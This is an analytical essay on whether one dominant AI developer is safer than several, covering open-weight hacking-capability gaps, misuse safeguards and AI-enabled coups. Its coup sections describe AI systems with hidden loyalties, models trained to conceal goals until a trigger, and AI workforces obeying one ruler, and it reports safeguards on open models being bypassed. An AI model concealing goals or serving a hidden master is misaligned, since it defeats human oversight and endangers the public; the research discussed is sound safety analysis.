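Such checks must catch roughly half of all dangerous systems before launch to offset the risk of adding a second developer. Suppose two careful developers test each other's systems and catch half of the dangerous ones. Each developer's risk falls from 10 to 5 percent, and the combined risk is 9.75 percent, slightly less than the 10 percent risk from one careful, unchecked developer. With three developers, the checks would have to catch about two thirds of the dangerous systems to keep the combined risk at 10 percent.

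Rivals don't always agree to check each other. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described a proposed contract under which the two companies would test each other's commercial models without keeping the data. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had collapsed after reaching the contracts stage.

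Independent evaluators could do some of this work. OpenAI has signed agreements promising four of them, including METR and Apollo Research, access to internal models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators face an imbalance of power with the companies they assess and possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator that one company shuts out can now work with another, which would not be possible if there were a single leader.

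### What may happen if nobody stops the others

The case for letting a leader stop other developers starts from a fear of what happens if the leader doesn't stop them. Seth Herd's online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* sets out this fear. He expects people who solve alignment to use it to build AI that follows their orders, partly because those in charge like power and partly because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values.

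Herd argues that as more groups get obedient AI that can improve itself, someone will eventually order theirs to hide, build up its abilities in secret and attack first. He thinks whoever attacks first will probably win, so even people who would prefer peace have to fear that somebody else will strike. The result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship. He adds that the worst person is likely to move first, since decent people are slower to risk mass destruction.

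A leader could prevent this by stopping the spread early, but Herd at first doubted that anyone would. If AI improves gradually, the first group with very capable AI won't have a miraculous weapon. It would have to hack into other projects to sabotage them and then watch the whole world for new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. Governments are more likely to try, but their attempts are also more likely to start a war.

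One commenter on Herd's essay sees a contradiction here, because if the first attacker wins, the first group with capable AI can also stop everyone else. Herd replied that stopping everyone might be possible but so bloody that the leader would put it off until it became bloodier. After further discussion he changed his mind, and now thinks the first groups probably will try because the danger of waiting will be so obvious. He hopes they will declare a worldwide halt to further development, enforce it with little violence and share the benefits of their AI widely.

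Herd also considers a version in which a few governments, instead of one, stop the spread of advanced AI together. He thinks they could survive with it for some time, as nine countries have so far survived with nuclear weapons, but not indefinitely.

### What stopping them would take

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, which put it close to the position Herd describes. It did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. The episode shows four things an AI leader would need.

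To stop other projects, the leader would have to detect them. In the summer of 1949 American intelligence still thought 1953 the most likely year for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. AI projects may be easier to find if they need huge data centres, but those centres also do harmless work. Suppose 1,000 sites are large enough and two of them secretly run dangerous projects. A method that catches 90 percent of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sites would flag about 12 sites, ten of them harmless. It would also have a 19 percent chance of missing at least one dangerous project.

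A single leader would need a way to stop the unsafe projects it found. Buying rivals or lobbying for a ban might work at home, but not against another country's military programme. There, the leader would have to rely on bargaining, sabotage or force.

The leader would also have to be willing to act. The United States had the atomic bomb and did not use it to stop the Soviet nuclear programme, which many people would now consider wise. A trustworthy leader might hesitate similarly, especially if it were relying on a detector that is usually wrong. A self-interested leader would be keener to shut down a profitable competitor than a dangerous project that threatened only strangers, and a malevolent leader would have the fewest scruples about acting.

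The power to stop unsafe projects would also need an end date. In 1946 the United States offered to hand atomic energy over to an international authority and give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the two countries never agreed. With AI, the end date might keep moving back as dangerous systems came to need fewer chips. If the number needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and the leader would have to monitor ordinary server rooms as well as giant data centres.

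Herd answers that the leader should use its obedient AI to work out how to build an AI with good values, and then hand control to the new one. One commenter objects that nobody could undo the handover if the values turned out to be wrong.

### Caution and trust

A leader that is the only developer must be careful with its own systems to reduce the number of dangerous launches, but it doesn't have to be kind. A malevolent leader with an excellent safety team could keep its risk at 10 percent, and the world would then face fewer accidents than with three equally careful developers.

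Stopping everyone else is different, because the leader must also decide which projects are unsafe. A leader with the power to shut down dangerous projects could also shut down safe ones. If it shut down the developers building defences against it, nobody would be left to make it give up that power on the agreed date. Power on that scale is close to domination even before the leader uses it to take over a government.

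The table shows how badly this can go even without malice. The reckless developer might sincerely believe that its two careful rivals are the dangerous ones and close them. If a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the closures lower the risk from about 60 percent to 50 percent. If one aligned system could have protected everyone, they raise the risk from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

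## Protection against misuse by outsiders

A leader can keep its own dangerous tools away from outsiders even if it cannot stop other developers. If only one developer has an AI that can help people break into power stations or design a virus, a criminal it turns away cannot get that help from another developer's AI.

Outsiders can get hold of dangerous AI in four ways:

- They steal a model's weights.
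- They download weights that a developer has published.
- They buy access like any other customer.
- They get it from a leader that favours them, as it might favour an allied security service.

Whether this protection needs a trustworthy leader depends on how outsiders get access to the AI. Almost any leader has a selfish reason to stop thieves, but it may also have a selfish reason to help a client it favours.

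### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask it or cut them off. To prevent this, a leader has to limit how many employees can copy the weights, look for spies among its staff and accept slower work.

Most leaders would want to protect their model weights from theft, because the weights are what they sell and what keeps them ahead. A malevolent leader may guard them best, since a stolen copy would give the people he wants to dominate the same weapon. A reckless leader may guard them badly because he thinks the danger of theft is exaggerated.

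A self-interested leader has less reason to protect old models. Suppose a company sells its newest model and keeps one from two years ago on a poorly protected server. If the old model were stolen, the company would lose few sales, but the thieves could still use it to attack a hospital.

Hadshar and Davidson looked at whether merging the Western projects would make weight theft less likely. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them, and probably the best security the American government can provide. If four projects each had a 5 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance that at least one project would lose them would be about 19 percent. A merged project would be safer if its own chance were below that.

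But the more serious attacks that a merger might attract could also come sooner. If the merged project needs two years to build defences against foreign intelligence services, and news of the merger brings their hackers within a year, it spends the second year without adequate defences. Size can also make a project harder to protect, since every extra employee or building gives attackers another way in. And a theft would do more damage, because the thief would get a model built with the chips of all four projects instead of just one.

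The United States could also secure several projects without merging them, by providing the protection itself or requiring companies to pay for it. In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson leave open whether one project's weights would be safer, but they think a merger is more likely to keep weights from criminals and small groups than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would try harder after a merger. The security argument for merging is therefore stronger when the concern is misuse than when it is the race between the two countries. It holds for any leader that spends enough on security, which probably excludes only reckless leaders.

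### Published weights

Many developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight or open models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, explains the trade-off in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. People can run an open model privately, adapt it and study it, and nobody can take it away. For the same reason, the developer can't watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

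A self-interested leader has a commercial reason not to publish its best model, since that would let competitors catch up. It has much less reason to hold back last year's model, and might give it away to take customers from smaller companies. A reckless leader might publish anything. A malevolent one would probably keep its best tools to itself, though it might publish a hacking tool to cause chaos in a country it disliked.

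Publishing weights also can't be undone, so a careless new chief executive who publishes them would end the protection, even if the leader had guarded them for ten years.

A leader that never publishes anything protects against misuse only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. After that, a criminal whom the leader refused to serve can download the other model instead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that researchers at Dream, a security company, had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

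### How closely open models follow

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open model's test score and count how long ago a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests of general ability. AISI does it for hacking, using a set of 70 short tasks and a group of simulated computer networks that the AI has to attack from beginning to end. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

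AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it was nearly seven months behind. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 could hack about as well as a closed model from February.

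Z.ai has since published a stronger model, GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives an American government estimate of how far behind it is. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's estimate. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest figure for general ability, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

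| Source | Date (2026) | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| US government, in The Straits Times | September | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The gap changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

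These figures may understate the leaders' advantage. Developers often tune their models to do well on public tests, and the online analysis *How far behind are open models* found that these tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The measurements also start when a closed model is released, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies tend to spend months testing a model before then.

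The gap is also wider on the hardest tasks. ExploitBench tests whether an AI can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. In tests by CAISI, another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, though in a different set of tests.

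Criminals can rent time on machines that already run open models, so they can use even models that are too big for most people to run themselves. One recommended setup for Kimi K3, for example, uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it used as a benchmark.

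### What a few months are worth

When the gap is this short, a careful leader cannot keep a dangerous ability away from outsiders for long. It can only give others time to prepare, and how much that helps depends on how fast they work. Suppose an AI finds 10,000 security holes in important software, and engineers can repair 1,500 a month. After four months, 4,000 holes would still be open, and the engineers would close the last of them in the seventh month.

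Security fixes can also help attackers, because browser developers often publish the corrected code before users get the update, and the code reveals the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

A single leader would by definition have a longer lead than any of today's companies. A two-year lead could give the world two years to prepare, unless someone stole the model's weights sooner. To protect people for longer, the leader would have to stop other developers from catching up, which takes far more power than refusing to serve a customer.

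All these measurements cover hacking or general ability. AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other dangers, such as biological weapons. Preparing for a new virus could take longer than repairing software, so a gap that is long enough to fix browsers may be much too short to develop vaccines.

### Customers who want to do harm

A leader that sells access to its AI has to find out who its customers are, filter their requests, investigate suspicious activity, ban offenders and keep repairing the safeguards as people find ways around them. These measures cost money and annoy honest customers.

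Effort on safeguards seems to make a difference. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests by Anthropic in which simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but others found similar weaknesses in Chinese open models. Irregular says GLM-5.3 refused none of its hacking tasks, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attacks in tests by the British and American institutes.

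A leader has a strong selfish reason to refuse to help terrorists who want to kill large numbers of people. A virus could infect the leader, his family and his customers, and a government would probably close a company that had helped to make it. This reason can apply even when the risk is small. Suppose a hypothetical company is worth $1 trillion, and a customer who pays $100,000 a year has a one-in-a-million chance of using its AI to start a pandemic that would destroy the company. The expected loss is $1 million, so the company turns the customer away.

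Suppose another customer pays the same amount and has a one-in-ten chance of using the AI to steal $5 million from small firms abroad. The expected harm is $500,000, five times what the customer pays. But the victims may never find out which AI the thieves used, and few of them could afford to sue in another country. A self-interested leader keeps this customer, who is 100,000 times more likely to do harm than the other.

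A leader with no rivals loses less by refusing customers who would misuse its AI, just as garages with less competition failed more cars at inspection. But it also has less to fear from a bad reputation, because honest customers can't go elsewhere, so it has no strong reason to refuse the dishonest ones.

A single leader may also refuse too much. A biologist who wants help with a vaccine may ask questions that look like a terrorist's. The company would be blamed for an attack but not for a vaccine that nobody invented, so a self-interested leader will tend to turn the biologist away. If there are several developers, she can try another.

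A reckless leader may switch off the misuse filters because customers complain about them. A malevolent leader has good reason to keep weapons from terrorists he does not control, since they could use them on him, but he may do nothing when a criminal gang uses his AI to harass his critics. Even a malevolent leader might therefore protect the public fairly well against mass murder, while leaving people he dislikes with no protection against smaller harms.

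### Who got Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 two developers decided for themselves who could use a dangerous ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and called it the first AI that could build sophisticated attacks on software from beginning to end without human help. It feared that criminals would soon have similar models, so it gave Mythos only to a limited group. Under Project Glasswing, organisations it trusted used the model to find and repair holes in important software. The partners included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

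In effect, Anthropic had to trust a partner, and many other people had to depend on the partner's software. This rule did some good for people who were not on the list. A small clinic that uses an Apple computer is safer when Apple fixes flaws in its software. A hospital that uses unusual software from a small supplier gained much less.

We cannot tell from the list whether Anthropic acted out of concern for others or self-interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and large companies are valuable customers, so a selfish developer might have drawn up a similar list. A malevolent one could have left out the organisations it planned to attack, and outsiders would have found it hard to work out why.

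OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in September. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to loosen the restrictions for more users through a programme called Daybreak. Organisations must register with OpenAI or Anthropic to use that company's most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

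The companies wrote the rules for admission, though governments may have had some say. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions a voluntary White House scheme that reviews some closed models for hacking risks but reportedly leaves out open ones. Cyber Security News' *China's New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* says American export controls apply to Mythos, but a trade outlet is weak evidence on a legal question.

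Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but it published the weights after two weeks. Five months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic reported that an open model with similar skills was available. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos.

Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a few months. It might have given them more, because Amodei dates the start of the delay to February and Anthropic did not announce Glasswing until April. A leader decides how much of its lead other people can use to prepare. A trustworthy leader would warn them early, while a self-interested one might first use the new ability to secure its own systems or to sell a security product.

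Restricting access also makes it harder for people to defend themselves. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't.

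Papadatos may well be right about most attacks. But the Hugging Face attack came from an AI built by OpenAI, a leading developer. If OpenAI had been the single leader and no good open models had existed, Hugging Face would have had to ask the company whose AI had attacked it for the tools to defend itself. It could have accepted that if the leader were trustworthy, but asking a malevolent leader would have been useless.

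### Clients the leader favours

Sometimes the leader knows what a client intends and wants to help anyway. Suppose an allied country's security service asks for an AI that can break into the phones of journalists who have fled abroad. The service pays well, and its government decides whether the leader may build two new data centres in that country. The leader doesn't depend on the journalists, but to protect them it has to refuse a client it does depend on.

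Only a trustworthy leader would reliably refuse, because self-interest gives a leader little reason to. The journalists buy nothing from the leader and can't sue it, so its only worry is an embarrassing leak. A reckless leader accepts the contract without asking what the tool is for. A malevolent leader might offer the tool before the service asks, if the journalists have been writing about that leader too.

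The leader's choices matter more if it has no rivals. If three developers have similar models, the service can take a refused request to another developer, so one refusal may achieve little. If a single leader refuses, the service has to wait until open models catch up. The leader can also refuse more safely, since the government can't threaten to give its business to an equally good competitor. A trustworthy leader would therefore protect the journalists better if it had no rivals.

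Under any other leader, the journalists would probably be worse off than if that leader had rivals. A rival that had no dealings with the service could sell them protection and would have a reason to expose the spying. A single leader that sells the service its best AI can sell the journalists a weaker one, or nothing.

A leader can also accept favours instead of money. If it supplies the service on condition that the outsider investigates an official who wants to regulate AI, it is using its AI to protect its own power as well as helping the outsider to do harm.

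## Abuse of power by the leader itself

A developer that helps a security service in return for an investigation into an unfriendly official relies on that service's power. With much more capable AI, the developer might be able to take power for itself. The fifth claim in the case for a single leader is that a good leader would use its power well.

If only one developer has the most capable AI, no other developer can use equally good AI to seize control of a country, or to resist if the leader tries to do so. Having a single leader therefore makes the world safer only if that leader would not try to seize control, or would fail even without an equally capable rival to stop it.

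The leader's character matters more for abuse of power than for accidents. A malevolent leader can prevent accidents as well as a kind one, but the danger of abuse comes from the leader's own goals. A long lead also helps a malevolent leader, who can prepare in private during the months that a trustworthy leader would spend on safety tests.

Rivals can also keep a selfish leader within the law without anyone noticing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a self-interested chief executive values ruling the country at 100 units and would lose 50 units if he tried and failed. He gains on average from trying only if his chance of success is above one third. While strong rivals hold that chance at 20 percent, he obeys the law. If the rivals disappear and his chance of success rises to 60 percent, he tries to take over. His character is the same in both cases, but outsiders may have thought he was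 decent when he was only being cautious.

### Why rulers need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. It focuses on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. The paper described such AI as far beyond the systems available at the time.

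The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can refuse to sign, and employees can go to the press. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency.

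A small group can carry out a coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Davidson and colleagues mention one in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 soldiers and one in Ghana that took ten. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson explains this with a theory from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they tend to capture radio stations. This rarely works in established democracies, because soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

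Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could free a would-be ruler from this dependence.

### AI workforces loyal to one person

A government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. This would remove a check on the ruler, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders.

This could happen without a plot. In one scenario from the report on coups, an army buys robots in a hurry because tension with a foreign power is rising. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so some of the robots carry out an illegal order. Leaders also have everyday reasons to want obedient AI. It is hard to specify when an AI should disobey, because a president has real authority over the army, and in a constitutional crisis both sides will claim that the law supports them.

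Davidson told AXRP that a robot army that obeys only the president would clearly violate the intention of the American constitution, but he is not confident that it would violate the text. He also thinks a coup plotter does not need most of the robots to be loyal. If 10 percent obey and the other 90 percent do nothing during a crisis, the plotter can present everyone else with a finished coup.

A single project makes this worse because every ministry and army unit would use its systems, so one decision about whom the systems obey would apply everywhere. With several suppliers, an army could divide its robots among them. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to seize power. He attributes this to manufacturers needing soldiers to operate the weapons and to several companies having to conspire together. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers,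 and a single AI developer would not need to conspire with other companies.

Having several suppliers gives less protection against a head of state, who can give all of them the same order or buy from whichever is most willing to sell. A trustworthy single leader could refuse to build the president a personal army, and the president would have no equally good supplier. The same is true of the security service that wants to spy on journalists. So in this one respect the world might be safer with a trustworthy single leader than with several ordinary companies, unless the president responded by taking over the leader.

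A reckless leader could make an abuse of power possible by accident. He might train the company's AI to obey him without question because objections slow the work down. Even if he has no wish to rule anyone, the next chief executive could use that AI to seize power.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI with a hidden loyalty would act like a spy, appearing to serve the army or ministry that bought it while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI project, though it could also be an official or a foreign government. They worry especially because AI systems increasingly help build other AI systems, so a hidden loyalty in a company's internal systems might spread to the products it sells to the state.

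Parliaments, courts and journalists can fight an AI that openly obeys one person, but a hidden loyalty would escape their scrutiny. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a particular moment, which shows that such concealment is possible. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought this kind of deception was still basic and easy to detect.

A single project makes inspection harder in two ways. First, good inspectors need to understand AI roughly as well as the people who built it. If one developer is years ahead, nobody outside has that knowledge, so the developer ends up vouching for itself. Second, the army cannot use one supplier's AI to check another's, or switch suppliers if it becomes suspicious of one.

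In the AXRP interview, Davidson also gives reasons such a plan might fail. A company cannot know what tests people will invent over the next five years, and one discovery would expose the plan. Armies use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, and their contractors and security staff look for foreign sabotage. A plotter who cannot predict whether he would get caught may never start. These obstacles are real, but some of them depend on outsiders continuing to get better at finding hidden goals. Rival developers are the obvious outsiders to do this, and a single leader has no rivals.

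Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raises a different doubt. An executive who successfully gives an AI a hidden loyalty has proof that an AI can hide its goals, so he should worry that it is also hiding goals of its own and will betray him. Davidson replies that the executive may have good internal tests, and that a company willing to sell the AI everywhere has already accepted most of that risk. A well-informed, self-interested leader might hold back for the reason Filan gives, but a reckless one will not.

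### Exclusive access to powerful AI

A ruler who wants to escape legal limits normally faces opponents whose lawyers, strategists and engineers are about as good as his own. If only he can use the most capable AI, they no longer match him. Courts, parties, journalists and generals then cannot work out what he is doing and respond in time to check him.

The imbalance could be very large. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company might have enough chips for 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run the equivalent of between 1 million and 10 billion people working without sleep.

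The paper predicts that access to the most capable AI will narrow within companies as well as between them. Many employees can now use new models months before the public can. Once AI does most of the research, a company may need few human researchers, and it may restrict its most dangerous systems to a handful of people. A chief executive could demand unrestricted access by arguing that it makes him more productive. Outsiders might not know how capable the system was.

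Competition pushes developers to sell their best models before someone else sells a better one. Without rivals, a leader can keep its best models to itself for as long as it likes, and the gap between it and everyone else grows.

A developer may not need a long head start to open that gap. Davidson estimated in 2025 that, once AI takes over AI research entirely, there was a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce the equivalent of three years of progress in four months. A developer four months behind would then be like someone with GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely hold a conversation, competing with someone who has ChatGPT. If so, one company in a close race might pull ahead to become the single leader within half a year, and a policy of keeping several developers would protect people only briefly.

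Davidson finds it unclear whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup on its own, unless one accepts very strong claims about what superintelligence could do, such as designing and building an army in secret within months. He thinks a ruler would more probably use AI advisers to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and the ministries. The three dangers therefore reinforce one another, and a single project increases all of them.

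### How a merger concentrates power

Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought note on merging the Western AI projects into one describes three ways a merger concentrates power.

1. It removes competitors. The merged project has more resources than any of its parts had, and fewer people have both the skill and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It also loses a commercial reason to make AI that serves its users rather than its maker.
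2. It reduces outsiders' access to AI. Companies that compete try to sell better products to more people at lower prices. A merged project feels little of that pressure, so everyone else has weaker tools. This could matter enormously if AI becomes the main way of getting things done.
3. It ties the project more closely to the government. There is only one president, who can pay far more attention to one project than to five. The project gains access to the state's resources, and each becomes less able to act as a check on the other.

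Suppose a newspaper suspects that a merged project is using its AI to help the president's party. Each of the three mechanisms has removed one source of help. The newspaper cannot ask a rival's engineers to examine the evidence, its own AI tools are several years old, and the officials who should investigate depend on the project for their daily work.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging is probably bad on balance, because concentrated power could lead to a permanent dictatorship and leave most people with less say over the future. They say they are very uncertain about this and list ways they could be wrong.

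The most serious objection is that a merger may add more risk than it removes. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many people who work on the subject give. Suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, the merger removes 1.6 points and adds 5, so it is a mistake. If the risk is 50 percent, the merger removes 10 points and is worth it. Two people who agree on the merger's effects can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead, because they estimate the risk of misalignment differently. The merger may not even reduce that risk by a fifth, given Hadshar and Davidson's doubts about the race with China.

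Another objection is that power may concentrate anyway. Training the best models keeps getting more expensive, and if only one company can eventually afford it, the alternative to a public project is a private monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson answer that high costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition law also works against monopolies.

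A third objection is that a government could design a merged project to have little power. The project might, for example, only train and test models and let many private companies adapt and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a well-designed merger could be better than badly regulated competition, and they think design quality matters more than the number of projects. But they have not seen a plan that convinces them. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, whereas a merged project would do so only because a policy required it, and the people running the project could get that policy changed.

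Their note is about the West, so a merged project might still have a Chinese rival eager to expose American abuses. But few Americans would believe that rival, and the Pentagon would not buy its robots. The rival could limit what the merged project did to other countries better than what the project did at home. A true single leader would have no rival anywhere.

### Several powerful developers could also abuse power

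People could also abuse power in a world without a single AI leader, so a fair comparison includes that risk. Davidson and colleagues think company executives or senior officials could seize power even if several companies had similar AI. Having more developers also means more people might try.

Suppose the head of each developer has a 10 percent chance of trying to seize power, independently of the others, and that an attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time when there is no rival to stop it.

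| Developers | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that someone seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 8% |
| Three | 80% | 22% |
| Three | 50% | 14% |
| Three | 20% | 6% |

With these invented numbers, having three developers is safer only if rivals reduce the success rate from 80 percent to below about 27 percent, which is a large reduction. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless think the risk is significantly higher with a sole project, which suggests they expect rivals to be good at stopping each other.

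Rivals may also deter attempts, as they deterred the self-interested chief executive. If half of the people who would have tried give up because their odds are worse, each developer's chance of an attempt falls to 5 percent. With three developers and a 50 percent success rate, the overall risk is then about 7 percent, slightly lower than with a single leader. The result depends heavily on how many would-be rulers bad odds would deter, since a fanatic might try anyway.

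Rivals do not help prevent abuse of power if they collude. Three chief executives could agree to divide power among themselves, and three people could keep that secret much more easily than thirty could. A president could also put pressure on all three companies at once.

Competing AIs could also fight a civil war if one company's AI tries to take over the army and another's tries to stop it. Seth Herd's fear that somebody will strike first applies here too. A single leader has no rival developer to fear, and this advantage holds even if the leader is selfish. But the leader and the government may still fear each other.

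The case for several developers is stronger after a successful seizure of power. Past dictators had to keep their generals and police chiefs satisfied, and some lost power when they failed to. Davidson and colleagues warn that a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace even his closest allies and might stay in power indefinitely. Someone may be able to undo the coup if another developer has comparable AI, but a ruler who controls the only advanced AI in the world may keep power and may be able to dominate other countries too.

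A single leader can keep weapons from terrorists better than several developers can, but it could also seize power itself. Davidson told AXRP that he considers AI-enabled coups a more important risk than AI-assisted biological attacks by terrorists, although he had not compared them in depth. Many people want more power, including some who already run the organisations that build AI, while very few want to kill everyone, and powerful people have every reason to stop those few. If he is right, better protection from terrorists does not justify having a single leader that cannot be kept from seizing power.

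### Who ends up in charge

The people who want power most may be the most likely to get it, which would make it harder to choose the leader carefully, as supporters of a single leader can propose. Suppose 5 percent of capable managers would abuse unlimited power, and they are five times as likely as the others to reach the top because they try harder and have fewer scruples. About 21 percent of the people at the top would then be potential abusers.

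Nobody knows how common such people are, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about it. Corrupt leaders in real organisations are also hard to learn from, because power may have corrupted them or they may have sought it because they were already corrupt. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, point out this difficulty and suggest that some traits may both help people to become leaders and make them worse ones. In one of their experiments, more extraverted leaders became selfish faster, but this was an average across leaders with little power and leaders with a lot, and they were reluctant to read much into it.

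Some leaders accept limits they could have avoided. George Washington gave up the American presidency after two terms, when no law required him to, and most of his successors followed his example until a constitutional amendment limited presidents to two terms. Washington shows that a trustworthy leader is possible, but his decision is famous partly because so many other victorious generals kept power.

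### Experiments on power and corruption

A leader who starts out decent may not stay that way. Bendahan and colleagues tested this by assigning power at random, so that any difference in behaviour between people with more and less power had to come from the power itself.

Their first experiment involved 478 business students at a Swiss university, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader divided money with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points and a lone follower 190. The leader could instead choose a fairer split, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and the followers lost 180. Both selfish options therefore reduced the group's total payout.

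The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose a selfish option.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Power seems to have doubled the rate of selfishness, but there are other possible explanations. Leaders with a fourth option could gain three times as much by being selfish, so they may have faced more temptation without becoming worse people. Leaders with three followers spread the same loss over more people, so each follower lost 20 points instead of 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge the second explanation and compare it to politicians who steal a little from every taxpayer. The comparison also fits an AI leader, which could take a little from billions of people.

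The second experiment tested whether people would break their own rules. Before anyone knew who would lead, all the participants said what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent chose the default, 16 percent the fairer split and only 3 percent the selfish option. The 168 people then appointed as leaders made 15 decisions in three stages of five. In the second stage, 72 of them got two more followers, and in the third they could also choose the very selfish option. The others kept one follower and the same three options throughout.

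Among the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47 percent of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. The estimated chance that a leader chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 percent as the leader gained power, but stayed at around 14 percent for the other leaders.

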